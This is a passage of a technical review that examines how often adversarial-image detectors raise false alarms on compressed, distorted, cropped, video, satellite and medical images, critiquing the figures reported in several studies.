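The overall FPR is about 27%, but that average would be of little help to anyone planning to use the detector. The FPR would be closer to 7% for a service that receives mostly high-quality files, and the detector could flag most of the harmless images sent to a service that receives heavily compressed ones. Images below quality 70 made up 27% of the total and caused about 71% of the false alarms. Even in the best group, the FPR was more than thirteen times the pilot's upper figure of 0.5%. Compression may not explain all of that gap, since the pilot measured its FPR on AI-made faces.

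The quality estimates are rough. Resizing a compressed photograph moves the block edges away from the positions a program checks, so the estimate may be too high. Some images in the top group could therefore have been heavily compressed.

Kim and colleagues also don't explain how they knew that the 6,002 images in the table, out of 24,404, were real. Telling real images from fake was the contest's task. If they relied on their own entry, the labels would be unreliable. That entry came second of 22, but ImageCLEF's results show that it recognised only 43% of one set of real images and 57% of another, partly because the team had chosen a threshold by raw counts. If a detector flagged an attacked image that was mislabelled as real, the correct detection would count as a false alarm.

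The upward trend is still believable, though the exact percentages are less reliable. The twenty distorted photographs were real, and compression gave them the pattern that the detector flags as suspicious.

### Distance from familiar faces

Kim and colleagues next tried the distance method of Lee and colleagues, which compares an image's activations with those of familiar images. They reasoned that an attack is designed to change the model's final decision and should produce unusual activations, whereas a compressed photograph, though damaged, should still resemble other photographs. They scored each image by the distance from its activations at the model's next-to-last layer to the centre of the nearer class (real or fake).

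They tested it on SigLIP+DINOv2, a classifier that specialises in AI-generated images, and on ForAda, which looks for altered faces. The AUROCs were:

| Deepfake classifier | Attacks against all harmless images | Attacks against real images at quality 80 | Attacks against real images compressed more heavily |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP+DINOv2 | 0.515 | 0.182 | 0.022 |
| ForAda | 0.427 | 0.072 | 0.010 |

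An AUROC of 0.022 means that the detector scores a heavily compressed real face as more suspicious than an attacked one about 98% of the time. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging the compressed photographs would miss nearly every attack. Reversing the score would not help much, because it was close to chance at separating attacked images from all the harmless images together.

The team then measured the distance at five layers of DINOv2, an image model that forms part of the first classifier, and combined the five distances into one score using logistic regression. They expected compression to disturb mostly the early layers and attacks to disturb mostly the late ones. In a pilot with 100 images per category, the combined score had an AUROC of 1.000 against each of the other categories: real images, clean fakes and compressed images.

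The results for individual layers do not fit the idea very neatly. Layers 9 and 19 separated attacks from compressed images perfectly, but layer 14, between them, scored 0.193. Such uneven results from 100 images of each kind are a reason for caution. Each layer of such a model has about a thousand activations, and 100 images are too few to estimate reliably how they normally vary together. If the team fitted the method to the same photographs that it then scored, those photographs would also look more normal than new ones.

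The detector flagged nothing on the full test set. It also missed all 1,002 of the team's own attacked faces, although its AUROC was still 1.000 in cross-validation, where a model trains on part of the data and predicts the rest. Because it flagged nothing, its false positive rate would have been zero, which looks excellent only if the missed attacks are ignored.

Both results can hold at once because AUROC measures only ranking. Before running the full test, Kim and colleagues had recalculated what counts as normal from the pilot and test images together. The average distance rose from 224 to 1,514, but the logistic regression kept the weights and cut-off it had learned from the shorter distances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it had learned to raise an alarm when

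d₁ − 2d₂ + 100 > 0

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances at two layers. An attack at distances 300 and 180 scores 40 and triggers the alarm. A harmless image at 200 and 200 scores −100 and passes. If every distance becomes 6.75 times as long, the attack scores −305 and the harmless image −1,250. The attack still ranks higher, so the AUROC is unchanged, but neither image raises an alarm.

Kim and colleagues attribute the longer distances to the greater variety of the full data. That explanation is incomplete, because more variety on its own makes Mahalanobis distances shorter. Their method of estimating the spread, Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, may have contributed. It evens out the estimated variances, and its effect is stronger when there are fewer images. If the true variance in some direction is 0.01 but the estimate from a small sample is 0.1, a shift of 0.5 adds 2.5 to the squared distance. With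 enough images to recover the true variance, the same shift adds 25.

A change of scale is probably not the only fault. The team tried five repairs, including one that returned the distances to a standard scale, and none caught more than 4.4% of its attacks. The recalculation had also used the contest images, which included attacked faces from the first round, so the method's estimate of normal data included attacks.

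### Change after a median filter

The third detector needs no reference images. Like the method of Xu and colleagues, it smooths the image with a median filter and checks how much the model's output changes:

score(x) = |f(T(x)) − f(x)|

Here T is a 3-by-3 median filter, and f is the deepfake classifier's logit, the raw number that it converts into a probability.

Using the logit matters because near 0 and 1, large changes in the logit barely change the probability. A logit of 10 corresponds to a probability of 0.99995, and at a logit of 40 a computer rounds the probability to 1. For one classifier, the filter shifted the logit by an average of 31 on attacked faces and 0.85 on real ones. When the team used probabilities instead, the shift on attacked faces was only 0.30 and the signal disappeared.

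The earliest version did work from probabilities, and it had the same problem with compressed images. With 100 images per category, it separated attacks on SigLIP+DINOv2 from clean fakes with an AUROC of 0.997. Against real images compressed at quality 80, the AUROC of a combined score from several classifiers fell to 0.530. On one classifier, combining three filters and measuring their effect on an inner layer as well as on the output raised the AUROC against compressed images to 0.998, but that version needed new weights for every classifier and every place it was used.

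Kim and colleagues therefore went back to one filter and compared six deepfake classifiers, all built on the image model CLIP. EFFORT did best, with AUROCs from 0.81 to 0.98 on uncompressed images. A much simpler classifier came second with 0.77 to 0.91, and the other four ranged from 0.41 to 0.78. The team had expected the classifiers that changed CLIP the least to respond most strongly to the filter, but the results did not show this. It is not known why EFFORT does so well.

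Compression weakened the signal. The table gives EFFORT's AUROC for four groups of attacked images, with a combination of four filters in the last column.

| Attacked images | Uncompressed | Quality 95 | Quality 80 | Quality 80, four filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's contest faces | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Other AI-generated images | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Face swaps | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
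| Faces with altered expressions | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

At JPEG quality 70, the figure for face swaps was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. No combination of filters the team tried gave a usable signal at that quality or below.

This is probably because JPEG has already removed the fine detail that the filter is supposed to remove. The weights in the four-filter combination support this explanation. On uncompressed images, the 3-by-3 median filter had the largest weight, at 2.09. At quality 80, its weight was about zero, and the largest weight belonged to a 5-by-5 filter, which also smooths coarser detail.

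The crop detector flagged compressed photographs as attacks. With the median-filter detector, attacks and harmless images instead become hard to tell apart, so the operator has to accept missed attacks, false alarms or both. The study gives no FPR for this detector, but it can be roughly related to the AUROCs. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 5% FPR would catch about 90% of attacks at an AUROC of 0.98, 54% at 0.89 and 16% at 0.68. The experiments also seem to have compressed the attacked and harmless images equally. In real uploads, quality varies from one image to the next, and a threshold that suits one quality may flag too many harmless images at another.

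Missed attacks still matter because they often work even after compression. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested attacks on other programs for spotting AI-made images. Light compression weakened the attacks slightly, but the programs generally still misjudged the attacked images.

Kim and colleagues suggest using EFFORT with one filter on good images, several filters on degraded ones, and another method below quality 70. An operator would first have to know each image's quality. For most uploads, they would have to estimate it, with the same uncertainty as in the crop experiment.

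The AUROC of 0.98 comes from attacks the team made for its own contest entry. The team also made the attacks in the other three groups, using a few standard methods, and it expects results against outside attackers to be closer to the 0.81 to 0.89 it found for those groups. An attack designed against EFFORT itself might fool both the classifier and the detector. The study was on ImageCLEF's conference programme for 24 September 2026, and there seems to be no replication or published reply yet.

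## Which everyday distortions raise false alarms, and by how much?

Noise and pixelation raised a detector's false-positive rate many times over in the most direct comparison so far, while changes in brightness, contrast and blur barely affected it. Yun and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10 with the layer-consistency detector described earlier. They set its threshold on 5,000 clean images, aiming for a 5% false-positive rate, and applied it to distorted versions of 5,000 others. They then reset the threshold for each distortion, using harmless images with that distortion, and left the rest of the detector unchanged.

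| Distortion | FPR at the original threshold | FPR after resetting the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.58% | – |
| Contrast | 4.68% | 4.50% |
| Brightness | 5.22% | 5.36% |
| Gaussian blur | 6.46% | 5.04% |
| Gaussian noise | 35.00% | 5.22% |
| Pixelation | 78.78% | 4.88% |

The false alarm rates for brightness and contrast changes were about the same as the 5.58% for undistorted images, given that chance alone can move a rate near 5% by half a point or more in a sample of 5,000. Blur added roughly a point. Pixelation, which replaces each small block of pixels with a single colour, set off the alarm on almost four in five images.

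The table ranks the distortions only at the settings tested. Yun and colleagues call the brightness and contrast changes mild and the pixelation and noise severe, but they don't say how strong each one was. Stronger brightening might well raise more false alarms. The classifier that Guérin and colleagues tested lost more than half its accuracy when they brightened its images fourfold.

Blur and pixelation both remove fine detail, but pixelation also adds hard edges where its blocks meet. These edges could disturb the early layers and create the mismatch that this detector flags, which is one possible reason for the gap between the two distortions. Another is that pixelation wipes out much of a 32-by-32 image, so the classifier may have misclassified many of these images. The results don't separate alarms on correctly classified images from alarms on misclassified ones, so some of the 78.78%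 might be useful to an operator who wants warnings about errors.

The last column was almost bound to come out near 5%, so it doesn't show that the new threshold fixes the detector. If 5% of one random sample of pixelated images exceed a threshold, about 5% of another sample will too, even if the detector scores images at random. The study doesn't give the share of attacks that still exceed the new threshold, which would be the useful figure.

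### Faint noise and heavy noise

In a separate test, Yun and colleagues varied the strength of random noise and kept only images whose predicted class stayed the same. The columns below show the FPR at three thresholds, set to flag 1%, 5% and 10% of clean images.

| Noise strength | 1% threshold | 5% threshold | 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.93% | 4.77% | 9.27% |
| 8/255 | 1.05% | 4.46% | 8.04% |
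| 32/255 | 12.38% | 17.51% | 22.16% |

Noise of 8/255, a common attack budget, caused no more false alarms than clean images did. At the 5% threshold, the same detector caught 99.27% of images altered by a repeated-step attack within that budget. This is good evidence that the detector responds to the direction of a change and not just its size, at least when the change is small.

Noise of 32/255 can move a pixel by an eighth of its full range. At that strength, the FPR exceeds its target by 11 to 13 points at all three thresholds. Heavy noise seems to leave most scores roughly unchanged but push about one image in eight far past all three thresholds. A stricter threshold would then help only a little. Moving from the 5% to the 1% setting removes four in five false alarms on clean images, but fewer than a third on heavily noisy ones.

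Heavier noise usually changes more predictions, and the test discards images whose predictions change. This may partly explain why Gaussian noise produced a higher false positive rate, 35.00%, in the five-distortion test, for which no such filter is reported. The noise in that test may also have been stronger.

### When blur and rotation count as attacks

*Provable Adversarial Detection* claims more broadly that its detector does not mistake natural corruptions for attacks. The detector represents each image by the classifier's activations and by a copy of the image with every pixel value rounded to a neighbouring prime number. A secret key determines whether each value is rounded up or down, so 0.38 becomes 0.37 or 0.41. The detector then finds the image's nearest neighbours among reference images in each representation. An attack should move the image among neighbours of the wrong class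 in the activations but change its neighbours in the rounded pixels much less. A second classifier learns to recognise that mismatch.

The evidence for the claim is thin. The paper describes a standard set of images corrupted in 15 ways, including fog, motion blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, but it tabulates results for only one, Gaussian noise. Besides the AUROC of 0.99 mentioned earlier, it gives an accuracy of 96.43%, a precision of 0.97 and a TPR of 0.96. It doesn't give the FPR, the noise strength or the name of the attack that it compared with the noise.

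The figures imply an FPR of about 3% if noisy images made up the harmless half of that test. If they were instead the half that the detector was supposed to flag, it flagged 96% of them. The surrounding text supports the first reading, but there is some reason for doubt because the paper's main experiments count several ordinary distortions as attacks, including Gaussian blur and an 8-degree rotation.

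The table shows how often three detectors flagged such images. The clean column is calculated from the paper's accuracy and detection figures, assuming half the test images were clean.

| Detector | Clean images flagged | Blurred images flagged | Rotated images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime quantization | 2% to 4% | 73.00% | 95.33% |
| Feature squeezing | about 21% | 24.50% | 26.60% |
| Distance from familiar images | about 13% | 12.40% | 13.30% |

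*Provable Adversarial Detection* presents the top row as a success. If the blur came from an unsteady hand, though, 73.00% is a false-positive rate, and the two older methods did far better. They flagged blurred and rotated images about as often as clean ones. (The older methods' high rates on clean images are largely a choice, since the researchers set their thresholds to flag 15% or 20% of the training images.)

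Two details weaken this conclusion. In the paper's examples of blurred images, the classifier's answer had changed, in one case from "car" to "truck". If the researchers kept only such images, the detector was at least flagging real errors. The detector also seems to have been trained on the same kinds of alteration used in the main test, since a separate experiment on unfamiliar attacks trained it on only two methods. It may therefore have flagged rotated images because its training data labelled them as attacks. A version trained only on faint, deliberate perturbations might not flag them.

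There is also little reason to expect the rounding step to protect compressed images. At four decimal places, it absorbs changes of at most about 0.0018. Neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image are 0.0039 apart, so even a one-level change from compression is too large for rounding to absorb reliably.

### Crops

Cropping moves the remaining pixels to new positions but leaves them otherwise intact. Hill (2026) encountered this problem in *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* while building a tool to show whether an AI image editor has reworked a photograph. The tool measures how much a copy differs from a stored original. An adversarial input detector has no original to compare against, so Hill's results apply to it only loosely.

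Hill's preliminary check did use adversarial images, however. It compared 100 photographs, altered by up to 10% of the pixel range, with harmless copies that were either saved as JPEGs at quality 85 or slightly resized. The tool divides each image into a 37 by 37 grid of patches, describes each patch with the image model DINOv2, and compares it with the patch at the same position in the original. The score is close to the largest of these differences. The scores separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000.

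The AUROC fell to 0.75 when Hill added harsher harmless changes, including a centre crop. An AUROC of 0.75 would result if, for example, a quarter of the harmless copies outscored every adversarial image and the rest outscored none. After a crop, the tool compares each patch with a different part of the scene, so a harmless copy can look heavily altered. A score based on one description of the whole image, which depends less on position, raised the AUROC to 0.989. The adversarial changes were about three times the usual 8/255 budget, so fainter attacks would probably be harder to tell from crops.

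Yun and colleagues also included crops in a side analysis of 12 combinations of datasets and models. The analysis used a simplified score that requires the clean original image, so it can't be used on real uploads, but it shows that one harmless distortion can be a poor substitute for another when setting a threshold. In each row of the table, the threshold is set to flag 5% of the harmless images named on the left.

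| Images used to set the threshold | Crops flagged | Mirror images flagged | Noisy images flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops | 5.00% | 26.61% | 22.31% | 96.12% |
| Mirror images | 23.68% | 5.00% | 23.27% | 97.76% |
| Noisy images | 65.60% | 54.25% | 5.01% | 79.83% |
| All three | 5.61% | 4.26% | 4.80% | 88.41% |

A developer who had prepared only for noise would have wrongly flagged about two in three cropped images and caught the fewest attacks. Preparing for noise, crops and mirror images together solved the false-alarm problem for those three distortions, but the detection rate was 8 to 9 percentage points lower than when preparing for only crops or only mirror images.

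### New photographs of familiar things

False alarms can also come from images that nobody has processed in an unusual way. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, tested this with CIFAR-10.1, a set of newly collected photographs of the same ten kinds of object as CIFAR-10. Their method judges a whole batch of images at once:

1. It takes 100 clean reference images and a batch of 50 incoming ones.
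2. It measures how widely the classifier's activations are spread in each group. It also adds random noise to every image and measures how the activations vary in response.
3. It pools the two groups and reshuffles them many times, to find out how large a difference chance alone produces.
4. It raises an alarm if the real difference exceeds 95% of the reshuffled ones.

If the incoming images are from the same source as the reference images, this procedure raises a false alarm on at most about 5% of batches. On CIFAR-10.1, the rate was 9.75% for the measure of spread and 7.77% for the response to noise. Zhou and colleagues recommend a test that combines the two measures but give no figure for it.

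A batch rate is not directly comparable with the image rates above. A thousand new photographs make 20 batches of 50, so a 9.75% rate means about two false alarms, whereas a detector that flags 5% of single images would raise 50. Each batch alarm applies to 50 photographs and doesn't show which of them might be attacks. If the system blocks every flagged batch, it blocks nearly 10% of harmless photographs.

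When the threshold was adjusted for the new photographs so that it flagged only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches, both measures still caught more than 99.5% of batches in which an attacker had altered all 50 images. In another experiment, the combined test caught 65.0% of batches of 50 when about one image in ten was adversarial, and 15.0% when about one in twenty was. The 15.0% figure is not far above the rate at which the separate measures flagged harmless new photographs before the threshold was adjusted.

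Larger batches help expose rare attacks, but they probably also make harmless differences easier to detect. Zhou and colleagues prove that the chance of an alarm approaches 100% as both groups grow, for any lasting difference in what the test measures, whatever its cause. New photographs that had an alarm rate of 8% to 10% in batches of 50 might therefore have a much higher rate in batches of 500, although the study tried only the smaller size. The researchers suggest testing whether a difference exceeds an acceptable amount rather than whether it exists, but somebody would have to decide how much harmless change is acceptable.

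### Screenshots, filters and messaging apps

Nobody seems to have published false-positive rates for adversarial input detectors on real screenshots, filtered phone photos, images from messaging apps or repeatedly uploaded files. The available evidence comes from simulations of single steps, such as compression or a change in contrast. The contest images that Kim and colleagues used are closer to real traffic because the team wasn't told how they had been compressed. The overall false-positive rate on those images was about 27%.

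Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026) do simulate screenshots in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, but they study programs that tell AI-made images from real photographs, which is a different task from spotting adversarial changes. Their attack altered only a band at the top or bottom of an AI-made image, where a meme caption might go. They designed it to keep working after approximate versions of resizing, compression and screenshot damage.

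Under attack, one program's AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.705, and its share of missed fakes rose from 5.5% to 78%. The study gives no false-positive rate for real photographs put through the same simulated steps. The 78% miss rate is also hard to reconcile with the 88.5% accuracy that Budhkar and colleagues report. They describe a dataset with equal numbers of real and fake images, so missing 78% of the fakes would limit accuracy to 61%.

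The effect of everyday edits can only be inferred from the individual distortions they involve. A photo filter that slightly brightens an image or adds a little contrast should cause few extra alarms in a detector like that of Yun and colleagues. A filter that imitates film grain adds noise, so its effect would depend on how much it adds. A screenshot may resize the picture, crop it and save it in another format. The effects of these distortions could add up, but their combined FPR can't be determined from their separate FPRs.

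Uploading an image repeatedly does not necessarily keep damaging it. When it is saved again with the same JPEG step sizes, most coefficients are already rounded. In the earlier example, a coefficient of 37 became 40 with a step of 8, and saving again with that step leaves it at 40. If the next website uses a step of 6, the coefficient becomes 42. Resizing or cropping between saves also moves the block boundaries, so the rounding starts over. An image saved by several apps with different settings is therefore likely to change more than one saved several times by the same app.

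### Video frames, bursts and repeated images

Some detectors look for signs that an attack is being prepared instead of for the finished adversarial image. An attacker who can't see inside a model can send it many slightly altered copies of an image, one after another, and keep the changes that make it less confident in the correct answer. In tests by Yun and colleagues, two such attacks were allowed 1,000 and 5,000 queries. A detector can store a compact description of each recent image and raise an alarm when too many new images closely resemble a stored one.

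Harmless users also send near-copies. A phone burst might contain ten almost identical pictures, and video is often recorded at 30 frames per second. If a detector allowed 50 near-copies, the burst would not trigger an alarm, but a clip less than two seconds long could. The result also depends on how the detector measures similarity. The scene in handheld video shifts slightly between frames, so a detector that compares images position by position might treat the frames as different images, much as Hill's tool did with crops. A fixed security camera pointed at an empty corridor is probably the worst case, because its frames may differ only in sensor noise.

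A popular meme could also cause false alarms if the detector pools all users' histories, since thousands of people may upload slightly different copies. Keeping a separate history for each account would avoid this, but an attacker could then spread queries over many accounts.

Measured false-alarm rates for bursts and video frames in such detectors are hard to find. In the nearest result, Zhou and colleagues applied their batch method to 40-frame video clips and reported no false alarms while catching 81.5% of attacked clips. They used 65 clips from two categories, archery and applying eye make-up. Even if all 65 served as harmless tests, the result would be compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 4.5%. Their method also compares frames with clean reference material rather than with a user's earlier queries, so it doesn't flag frames merely for resembling one another.

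## What happens on medical, satellite and scientific data?

Satellite images and medical scans can trigger false alarms even when they aren't degraded, because they look different from the photographs developers usually use to set a detector's threshold. In one test, a detector with a threshold set on ordinary photographs flagged more than half of normal satellite images.

A satellite image has no horizon and no obvious right way up, and a single texture, such as crops, roofs or waves, may fill the whole frame. Many satellites also record more than red, green and blue. *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector* (2021) describes the output of their sensors as a data cube, with two dimensions for position and a channel for each band of wavelengths.

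Medical images differ from photographs in other ways. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* that X-ray, CT, MRI and ultrasound each have their own range of brightness values, that anatomy looks much the same from one patient to the next, and that the signs of disease may cover only a few pixels. *AdverX-Ray* (2025) reports that the noise also varies with the equipment, the imaging conditions and the patient. Replacing a scanner may therefore change every image a hospital sends to a detector.

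### Satellite images judged by a photograph threshold

*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) tested eight detectors on EuroSAT, a collection of small satellite pictures of land such as forest, crops and housing. The detectors protected CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text. Wan and Yang set each detector's threshold once on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and once on 3,000 normal EuroSAT images, aiming each time for an FPR of at most 0.5%. They then tested the detectors on 2,000 normal EuroSAT images and on attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 3/255.

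| Detector | FPR, ImageNet threshold | FPR, satellite threshold | Attacks caught, ImageNet threshold | Attacks caught, satellite threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoLID | 56.95% | 0.20% | 84.16% | 28.71% |
| ResidualDiag | 34.90% | 0.30% | 93.07% | 31.68% |
| ResidualMSE | 33.00% | 0.25% | 91.09% | 26.73% |
| Feature squeezing | 0.45% | 0.15% | 38.61% | 34.65% |
| CSR | 0.05% | 0.20% | 89.11% | 97.03% |
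| TTP | 0.05% | 0.05% | 99.01% | 99.01% |
| VoteAlign | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Defend-CLIP | 0.00% | 0.45% | 8.91% | 52.48% |

GeoLID uses the neighbourhood measure described earlier, which estimates how quickly the number of similar images grows with distance. With the satellite threshold, its false alarms fell from 1,139 to 4, but it also missed about two-thirds of the attacks it had caught before. Changing the threshold doesn't change the scores, so those attacks must have scored lower than some normal satellite images. The original detection rate of 84.16% is less impressive than it looks, because the false alarm rate was 56.95%, and flagging that share of all images at random would catch about 57% of attacks.

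GeoLID was already a weak detector without the satellite threshold. On ImageNet itself, it caught only 22.31% of similar attacks, at a stricter target of 0.1%. The two residual detectors, which Wan and Yang included as their own comparison methods, show the same pattern on EuroSAT.

Feature squeezing, CSR, TTP and VoteAlign raised false alarms on less than 0.5% of images with either threshold, so a new kind of image need not cause many false alarms. This may be because the first three compare the model's response to an image with its response to an altered copy. Feature squeezing simplifies the copy, CSR filters its frequencies and TTP pads its edges. Anything that all satellite images have in common affects both responses, so its effect may partly cancel out. This doesn't explain the result for VoteAlign, which scores the model's activations without making a copy and raised no false alarms.

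Defend-CLIP had the opposite problem. Its ImageNet threshold was too high for satellite images, so it raised no false alarms but missed more than nine in ten attacks. An operator who looked only at the FPR would not have noticed the missed attacks. The new threshold raised the detection rate to 52.48% and produced nine false alarms in 2,000 images.

Wan and Yang ran the same test on Food101, which contains photographs of meals, and DTD, which contains pictures of textures. GeoLID and ResidualDiag again did much worse than the others suggest is possible:

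| Images | Detector | FPR, ImageNet threshold | FPR, own threshold | Attacks caught, ImageNet threshold | Attacks caught, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | GeoLID | 2.00% | 0.20% | 74.63% | 44.78% |
| Food | ResidualDiag | 3.95% | 0.20% | 49.75% | 9.45% |
| Textures | GeoLID | 0.90% | 0.55% | 57.00% | 47.00% |
| Textures | ResidualDiag | 6.60% | 0.35% | 57.00% | 1.00% |

GeoLID flagged fewer than 1% of the texture pictures, so repeated texture alone is unlikely to explain its trouble with satellite images. Image size may have contributed, because EuroSAT pictures are only 64 pixels wide and enlarging them to CLIP's usual 224 leaves them smoother than most photographs. The texture results also show that a detector can have a fairly low FPR at the old threshold and still not be useful. ResidualDiag wrongly flagged about one texture picture in fifteen at that threshold, but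 it caught only 1% of attacks at a suitable one.

The detection rates are less precise than their decimal places imply. Wan and Yang counted an attack only if CLIP labelled the image correctly before it and incorrectly after it. The EuroSAT percentages are consistent with a total of 101 such attacks, so one image changes the rate by about one percentage point. They started with 256 images, and CLIP had probably mislabelled most of the rest before any attack. GeoLID may therefore have raised some of its alarms on images that CLIP got wrong. The false-alarm counts are more reliable, though zero alarms in 2,000 images is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15%.

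### Cloud, haze and extra bands

The EuroSAT test covers a change in image subject, but it doesn't isolate the effects of weather or sensor noise. It also doesn't test extra spectral bands, because CLIP accepts only three colour channels.

No published study seems to report how often attack detectors flag cloudy satellite images, which is the most obvious gap in the evidence. Most of Earth lies under cloud or haze, according to *Explaining the Effects of Clouds on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (Gawlikowski, Ebel and colleagues, 2022), which examines how classifiers trained on cloud-free images fail on cloudy ones. A detector with a threshold set on clear images could well raise more false alarms on cloudy ones, because cloud hides detail and makes many classifiers less certain.

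Adding cloudy images to the calibration set would probably reduce those alarms, but it could also let attacks through. Attacks that resemble cloud already exist (*Defense against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object Detection*, 2023), as do attacks that resemble fog (*Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, 2026).

A false alarm on a satellite image causes a short delay if an analyst can check the image, but leaves a gap in the map if the system discards it. After a flood, GeoLID with its ImageNet threshold could remove more than half of the images that a relief team needs. Cloud from storms and smoke from fires might also make false alarms most common when maps are most urgent. These are inferences from the alarm rates, since Wan and Yang did not measure any effect on mapping.

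### Were attacks on medical images easy to detect?

An early study suggested that attacks on medical images might be easier to detect. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, attacked classifiers for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and close-up photographs of skin. The stronger attacks brought accuracy below 1% with a change of just 1/255 per pixel. But a simple detector, trained on the classifier's activations for clean and attacked images, separated the two with an AUROC above 0.98 for every attack and type of image.

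Ma and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the task. A classifier that looks for one kind of lesion responds to a small part of the image, and most of its activations stay low. An attack changes activations far from the lesion, where the change is easy to detect. A photograph of a street or a cat already produces high activations across much of the network, so the same change is harder to detect.

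The harmless images in that study were clean and came from the same collections as the detector's training data, and the classifier had labelled them all correctly. The retinal photographs were taken under varied imaging conditions, but the same mixture appeared in training and testing. The skin test was also small, with at most 107 clean images.

The neighbourhood measure, which several of the same researchers helped develop in 2018, had an AUROC of only 0.65 against the one-step attack on skin images. The study reports no FPR at a fixed threshold, so it is hard to tell from even the best figures how many false alarms a detector would raise.

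Later work makes the result look less general. In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) trained five detectors on chest CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI scans. Against attacks of about 1/255, the best detector classified 100% of CT and mammogram images correctly as clean or attacked, but only 90.0% of MRI images. Detection also got worse as attacks became fainter.

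For MRI, most of the detector's errors seem to have been false alarms. The test used equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so the detector's accuracy of 90.0% means the FPR and the share of missed attacks add up to 20%. In a second experiment, Joel and colleagues removed every flagged image and measured the cancer classifier's accuracy on the rest, counting each wrongly removed clean image as a failure. The classifier's accuracy was 92.4% on clean MRI images but only 74.07% in this test. That is consistent with the detector removing nearly all the attacked images and about a fifth of the clean ones, because 80% of 92.4% is about 74%.

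Missed attacks alone cannot explain the figures, because the detector would have had to miss about 28% of attacks, which would have put its accuracy at 86%. The 20% false positive rate is a rough estimate, since the two experiments used slightly different attacks. A change of hospital can't explain the false positives, because all the MRI scans came from one institution.

Attackers have also adapted to detectors that look for unusual activations. *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023) describes attacks that get past these detectors by keeping a medical image's activations close to normal. Simple image quality checks may also fail for software that builds MRI images from raw scanner data. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026), standard quality measures did not reveal the altered inputs.

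### A noise test for X-rays, MRI and retinal photographs

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) gives the clearest false-alarm figures for medical images. Its detector is a version of the noise test described earlier, for classifiers whose output runs from 0 (healthy) to 1 (diseased). It adds noise to each scan eight times and takes the median change in the output. The threshold is normally twice the standard deviation of the changes seen on clean scans.

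One study tested a detector on children's chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, using three classifiers and four attacks. The detector's false positive rate ranged from 0.9% to 5.9%, averaging 3.0%, and it caught an average of 94.8% of successful attacks.

An FPR of a few percent is close to what the threshold rule should produce, because if the changes followed a bell curve, about 5% of clean scans would have a change more than two standard deviations from the average. The clean scans came from the same public collections as the classifiers' training images, and the main test left out every scan that the classifier got wrong. The figures are therefore good evidence of the FPR on clear-cut scans from a familiar source, but only weak evidence of what it would be at a new clinic.

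The retinal photographs came from three different cameras. Comparing them could have shown whether the FPR depends on the camera, but Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska don't report results by camera. With one classifier, the average FPR on these photographs was 4.3%. If each camera took a third of them, the same average could result from an FPR of about 13% for one camera and zero for the other two.

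False alarms are more common when the classifier is unsure. For one chest X-ray classifier, the detector flagged 1.8% of clean scans on which the output was within 0.2 of the right answer. If the threshold stayed the same throughout, the published counts imply a rate of about 7% for scans that the classifier got right less confidently. Those are probably the scans a doctor would most want to check anyway.

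Low-dose X-rays contain more noise, so they might cause more false alarms, as grainy photographs might, but nobody has tested the detector on them. The attacks were also easy for a noise test to detect, because the iterative ones stopped as soon as the classifier's answer changed. The paper concludes that attackers cannot adapt to the method, but it doesn't test an attack that pushes a scan further past the decision boundary. Catching such attacks might require stronger test noise, which would tend to raise the false positive rate.

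### Other scanners, hospitals and artefacts

None of these medical studies reports how often a detector flags harmless scans from a different machine or hospital. The closest evidence comes from programs that look for any change in the data, whether or not an attacker caused it.

*Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (2021) tested a program that detects changes in data on tissue scans used to diagnose cancer. The researchers set it to raise a false alarm about once in every 5,000 scans from three familiar hospitals. When they switched to scans from a fourth hospital, it raised an alarm after about 53 scans on average. This alarm was correct for a change detector, because classifiers trained on the first three hospitals are less accurate on the fourth, but it would be a false alarm for an attack detector. The result shows only that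 the fourth hospital's scans differ enough for the change to be detectable, and an attack detector may measure something that the change of hospital doesn't affect.

A better test would be to scan the same material on several machines. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* did this with 224 tissue slides and three scanners to check a model that looks for a sign of a particular type of lung cancer. The patients and the disease stay the same, so any difference in scores comes from the scanning. Anyone with access to the images could run an attack detector on them and count the alarms for each scanner.

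*Filtered-ViT* (2025) notes that an attack confined to one patch of a medical image can resemble an ordinary artefact, such as an obstruction or a scanner defect. A detector that looks for such patches might therefore flag a pacemaker or a metal implant, although nobody seems to have measured this.

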